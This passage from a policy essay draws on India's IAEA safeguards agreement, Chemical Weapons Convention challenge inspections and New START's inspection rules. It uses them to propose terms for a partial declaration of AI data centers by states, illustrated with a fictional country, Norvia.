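Because India stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most foreign suppliers refused for decades to sell it reactors or fuel. In July 2005, India agreed with the United States to separate its civil nuclear plants from its military ones and open the civil ones to IAEA inspection. In return, the United States would work to reopen nuclear trade with India.

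India's separation plan, which its Ministry of External Affairs published in *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006), offered 14 of 22 ordinary power reactors for safeguards by 2014. Four of the 14 were already under safeguards. The offer would raise the safeguarded share of ordinary power reactor capacity from 19% to 65%.

India alone decided which facilities counted as civil. It would exclude even a plant that did no military work if the plant was inside "a larger hub of strategic significance". It also excluded both of its fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume.

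India was therefore about as free as China to choose its list. But once a facility is on the list, the terms in the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009) are much stricter than those in any voluntary offer:

- Safeguards on a listed facility end only after India and the IAEA jointly find that it is no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity.
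- India may move safeguarded material to an unlisted site only after the IAEA has arranged to apply safeguards there.
- India may take material out of safeguards by putting in an equivalent amount of the same element, but the IAEA must agree to the swap.
- The agreement ends only when nothing is left under safeguards or when both sides consent.

The United States can free a fuel factory from inspection by sending a notice, whereas India would have to persuade the IAEA that the factory was no longer usable. However, the preamble to India's agreement says India "may take corrective measures" to keep its reactors running if foreign fuel supplies stop. The agreement does not define those measures, so it is unclear whether India could cite them to take a reactor out of safeguards.

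Critics mostly objected to what India had left out. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that American non-proliferation experts believed a plan's credibility depends on the types of facility it covers as well as their number. The number of facilities in India's offer looked generous, but the offer left out the breeders, which could supply especially large amounts of plutonium for bombs. *Atoms for War?* quotes Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, who accused the US government of giving in to India's "nuclear bomb lobby" to meet a summit deadline.

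Robertson and Carlson, in *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs* (2016), found that India's plan to separate its civilian and military nuclear plants had left three categories: civilian plants under safeguards, civilian plants outside safeguards, and military plants. They also warned that some civilian plants could add to India's stock of unsafeguarded weapons-usable material without breaking the agreement.

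India offered its Tarapur reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, for safeguards in "campaign" mode. Inspectors are present while the plant processes fuel from a safeguarded reactor, but afterward it can process other fuel without them. An Indian article, *Critical Analysis of India’s Safeguards Agreement INFCIRC/754*, says the negotiators made sure India would have no flexibility to use safeguarded items for unsafeguarded work. That may be true of the fuel, but the plant itself can still alternate between safeguarded and unsafeguarded work. Similarly, a data hall that inspectors saw only while it ran declared jobs could run undeclared ones at other times.

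The list was blank when the IAEA published the agreement in May 2009, but the agency's index page for the *Agreement Between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* records 11 additions between November 2009 and January 2023. According to Hiroshima Prefecture (2026), India had 16 facilities under safeguards or holding safeguarded material in 2024, compared with ten in the five nuclear-weapon states combined. Eleven of India's 16 were power reactors, three short of the planned 14, though the IAEA counts facilities and may treat a pair of reactors as one.

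The agreement gives the IAEA no way to look for what India has not listed. India's Additional Protocol requires reports on exports but does not allow visits to unlisted sites (draft in IAEA, *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the Government of India*, 2009).

### Chemical weapons: a right to look anywhere

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, leaves much less to a state's choice. Each member must declare all its chemical weapons and the plants that made them, as well as civilian plants that handle certain chemicals above set amounts. For example, a state must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year, even if it would rather keep the plant private. Factories use phosgene to make plastics, and armies once used it as a poison gas.

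The convention also deals with sites that a state fails to declare. Under Article IX, any member may request a *challenge inspection* of any place in another member's territory. The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, can stop a request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The inspected state may cover equipment and papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, but it may not turn the inspectors away.

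No member had ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have instead asked for less formal missions, in countries including Syria, Iraq, Malaysia and the United Kingdom. The OPCW still trains inspectors for challenge inspections, but in May 2025, 51 of its 193 members had not yet said where inspectors could enter the country, and 107 had not yet said which radio frequencies inspectors could use.

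Syria's case suggests that an unused right to challenge a declaration does not deter states from leaving things out. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and submitted an incomplete declaration. After the government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, its former weapons experts told the OPCW about undeclared items at one location, which inspectors visited in early 2026 (OPCW, 2026). That March, a UN official, Adedeji Ebo, told the Security Council that more than a hundred other sites may have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons program, according to Rev's transcript, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026).

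Any member could have demanded to see those sites while Assad was in power. In April 2018, after a chemical attack in Douma, a US-led coalition bombed Syrian targets. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that nobody did because states don't use formal challenges when a great power backs the suspected state, as Russia backed Syria.

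Using inspection rights also costs money. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid, and might have to pause destroying banned munitions in Syria. An inspectorate for data centers would face the same risk if much of its money came from the states with the most compute to inspect.

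### New START: a full list, and inspectors who pick from it

Under New START, which took effect in February 2011, the United States and Russia gave each other a complete account of their long-range missiles, bombers and launchers twice a year, including where they were based. Each missile had its own identification number, and each side told the other when one moved.

Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. The inspectors named the base only after they had landed in the country. At a missile base, their hosts told them how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors then picked one missile and checked its number.

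A few checks under such rules can reveal a good deal. Suppose a country reports one warhead on every missile but has secretly put three on a fifth of them. If inspectors pick one missile at random on each of ten visits, the chance that they catch at least one false report is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The sample is informative because the list is supposed to contain every missile and the hosts can't predict which one the inspectors will pick. Under a voluntary offer, the IAEA also picks what to inspect, but only from the facilities the state has chosen to list.

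Under New START, each side relied on its own satellites to search undeclared places, since inspectors had no right to search them. Both sides promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide weapons from them. In a database of 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses that protect this kind of surveillance and seven that forbid concealment, all in bilateral treaties. A state could promise not to disguise its data centers without giving up much secrecy, and the promise would make the satellite searches that outsiders already conduct more reliable.

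They also found that bilateral treaties used the two parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. If the United States and China exchanged lists of data centers, each could send its own inspectors, so neither would have to wait for a new agency or trust that agency's staff.

The treaty's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States then withheld its own data. The treaty expired in early 2026, according to a review of disarmament agreements by Ouvry, a maker of protective equipment.

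A similar breakdown would do more damage to an agreement on compute. Missile forces change slowly, so an account from early 2023 was still a fair guide three years later. At the growth rate Josh You estimates, quarterly sales of AI computing power would rise almost 16-fold in three years, so the last declaration before the breakdown would cover a small fraction of the compute that existed by then.

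### Six terms for data centers

The table adapts these rules to a partial compute declaration. This is reasoning by analogy, not a summary of published proposals.

| Term | Gap it closes | What it would reveal | Why a state might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every site above a set size | The state leaves out the sites that matter most | Where its military data centers are, unless they are exempt | It wants to protect military work or a favored company |
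| Declare a total for all compute left out | Nobody knows how much is off the list | The scale of its secret capacity | A rival could learn how strong or weak it is |
| Give notice and allow an inspection before removing a site | A site leaves the list for one training run and then returns | What the site contains just before sensitive work starts | It may want the site quickly in a crisis |
| Track chips that leave a listed site | Declared chips go to an unlisted site | Which unlisted sites receive chips | A few tracked chips could expose a secret site |
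| Allow visits to suspected unlisted sites | Nobody can check a site the state has hidden | Possibly secrets unrelated to AI | Rivals could use the visits to spy |
| Follow a timetable for widening the list | The first list becomes the final one | Little at first | It would give up bargaining power before knowing what it will get in return |

A stricter agreement could set a size threshold. Suppose the fictional state of Norvia, with 20 large data centers and the equivalent of 2 million H100s, had to list every site above 50,000 H100-equivalents. It would list its three training campuses, six cloud sites and two military sites. The list would cover 91% of its compute, compared with 33% when Norvia chose 15 sites for itself. It would also be shorter, because the nine older sites, with 20,000 each, would fall below the threshold.

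If Norvia won an exemption for its military sites, coverage would still be 84%. The exemption would have to depend on who owns and runs each site, because otherwise Norvia could exempt its campuses by calling them military.

A threshold gives a state a reason to build just below it. Nine unlisted sites of 45,000 H100-equivalents each would together match one campus. Negotiators could limit this by counting sites as one if they have the same owner and fast connections between them, though inspectors would then have to know about the connections.

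**A partial declaration could be required to state the total it leaves out.** India in effect did this in its plan. It published the number of its reactors and the share of capacity it would list, so readers could work out that 35% of its ordinary nuclear generating capacity would stay outside safeguards.

Norvia could likewise list its 18 civilian sites and declare another 140,000 H100-equivalents elsewhere, without saying where, for a total of 2 million. If outsiders estimated the national stock at 1.8 million to 2.4 million, the declared total would fit their estimates, but Norvia could still have another 400,000 that it had not declared.

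The number of chips left off the list would be hard to confirm. Declaring it is useful mainly because any larger omission would make the declaration false. If Norvia has said that only 140,000 chips are off the list, an official who sees a purchase order for 300,000 unlisted chips has evidence of a breach. Without that figure, Norvia could leave out whatever it liked, and the order would show nothing improper. A government that did not want to give an exact figure could promise a ceiling instead, such as 200,000.

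A stricter agreement could require notice and inspection before a country removes a facility from its list. If Norvia had to give 90 days' notice, it could no longer take a campus off the list a week before a three-month training run. Inspectors could count the chips there during those 90 days. Norvia would then have to add the campus to its declared total for unlisted compute, which would rise from 140,000 chips to 540,000. Other governments would see the increase, but they would not learn what the campus was doing.

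India's stricter rule might be easier to accept for data centers than for reactors, because chips become outdated much sooner. Norvia could promise to keep a site listed until it scrapped the chips there, and the promise would last only about as long as the chips were useful.

The main objection will come from defense ministries, which may want to use a civilian campus in an emergency. Negotiators could let a state remove a campus from its list without notice in an emergency, but allow the other parties to suspend their own obligations when it does. Norvia would keep its freedom to act but would have a reason not to claim a false emergency.

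**Tracking chips that leave.** Under India's rule, material stays under safeguards when it moves. Under the same rule, Norvia could send 10,000 chips from a listed campus to a military site only after inspectors had arranged to monitor them there. Norvia's armed forces would almost certainly refuse that monitoring. A version of India's swap would be easier to accept, with Norvia allowed to move the chips if it placed 10,000 equivalent ones, not already listed, under inspection elsewhere.

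This term accomplishes less for AI compute than for uranium. Norvia could have new chips delivered straight to an unlisted site, so they would never pass through a listed one. It could also copy a half-trained model to an unlisted site and leave the chips at the listed one. Tracking chips from the factory would close only the first gap.

Visits to suspected sites could confirm that a large data center existed and roughly how big it was, but might not show what it had been doing. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before a challenge inspection team lands in the country, but it then has up to 108 hours before it must let the team into the site. On that schedule, Norvia would have about five days. It could stop a forbidden training run in minutes, but emptying a 400,000-chip campus would mean removing 50,000 eight-chip servers, or 10,000 a day,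 and satellites would probably see the trucks.

The bigger problem is getting anyone to ask for a visit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers, so that no government has to accuse another. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, and anomalies in the computing data would set off an inspection. For Norvia, the trigger might be an unlisted building with a steady demand of 50 megawatts, roughly what 50,000 H100s draw. Some factories and cryptocurrency mines would also set it off, but a visit would be less insulting if everyone knew it followed automatically from a measurement.

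Automatic triggers would still leave some political difficulty. Much of the electricity data would come from the state under suspicion, and that state could still refuse to let inspectors in. Other governments would at least see that it had refused an inspection it had agreed to in advance. A yearly limit on visits, like New START's limit of 18, would ease the fear that rivals would use inspections for spying.

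A partial declaration would be worth more with a timetable for adding sites. Norvia might start with the 15 sites it is willing to list, then add one training campus a year. If its total compute stayed the same, the declared share would rise from 33% to 53% after one year, 73% after two and 93% after three.

But compute is unlikely to stay the same. If Norvia doubled its compute over those three years and listed none of the new sites, coverage would end at 47%, even though it had kept every promise in the timetable. The timetable should therefore set a share of total compute to be listed by each date, rather than name sites. Norvia could promise to list 50% after one year and 90% after three, and it would have to list new sites as its compute grew. It would also have to declare the total for its unlisted compute, because nobody could otherwise calculate the share.

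Some of the six terms would be easier to get than others. A size threshold with a military exemption, a ceiling on unlisted compute and a notice period would not require a state to let anyone into a secret site, and together they would correct much of the weakness of a voluntary list. Tracking chips into military sites and visiting suspected sites would require much larger concessions, and the Chemical Weapons Convention shows that governments may not use such visits even after winning the right to them.

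### Start small, or hold out for more?

Governments would disagree over whether to accept a weak list now or insist on these terms from the beginning.

There is good evidence that insisting on completeness can prevent an agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could not require inspections of every member because the Soviet Union refused them. India said in 2006 that it was "not in a position" to accept safeguards on its breeders. If the United States had insisted on them, India might have kept the other reactors off the list as well. Baker's advice to start with an incomplete system for AI also supports accepting a partial declaration, as does the practice that inspectors would gain.

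Skeptics can answer that other states have the most leverage when negotiating the first agreement, because a state that already has its reward has little reason to add anything. Kimball made a similar complaint about India, arguing that the United States was in a hurry and dropped a demand it could not easily raise again.

The five voluntary offers mostly support the skeptics. France had 17 eligible facilities in 2018 and, according to Hiroshima Prefecture, still had 17 in 2024. The number of selected facilities across the five states had fallen to ten by 2022, as Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024) shows, and was still ten in 2024. The American list grew after 1980, but the original promise already covered new civil plants.

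Other countries have kept asking for stricter terms. In 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, called on the nuclear-weapon states to accept comprehensive safeguards. South Africa complained that some of them had withdrawn material they had declared surplus to their weapons programs. The treaty's review conference, the obvious place to seek such changes, ended in May 2026 without an agreed document for the third time in a row. *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) attributes that failure largely to a dispute over Iran, so it doesn't show how countries judged the voluntary offers, but it does show how hard it is to strengthen terms later.

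India's case is somewhat more encouraging. Its list grew for 13 years after the agreement took effect, because the separation plan had already set how many reactors India would add and by when. But the list never came to include what India had refused at the start. Robertson and Carlson reported that, as of 2016, India still had not placed its new breeder reactor under safeguards.

In both cases, lists grew where the first agreement required them to and rarely grew further. This suggests that a declaration can start with few inspections if the rules are strict from the start. Norvia could let inspectors into a single campus in the first year, as long as the agreement already contained the size threshold, the limits on removal and the dates for adding the rest. Without those terms, inspectors would probably still have access to only that campus ten years later.

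Norvia would also need a reason to sign. India accepted near-permanent safeguards because it wanted foreign fuel and reactors, and under its agreement, access to the international fuel market is "an essential basis" of its consent. The closest equivalent for AI would be access to advanced chips. A country that imports them might agree to list every large data center in exchange for a reliable supply, and the seller could make listing a condition of each delivery. That offer would be worth much less to China, which increasingly makes its own chips, and nothing to the United States, whose companies design most of the world's supply. The most likely incentive for either of them to list its data centers is that the other would do the same.
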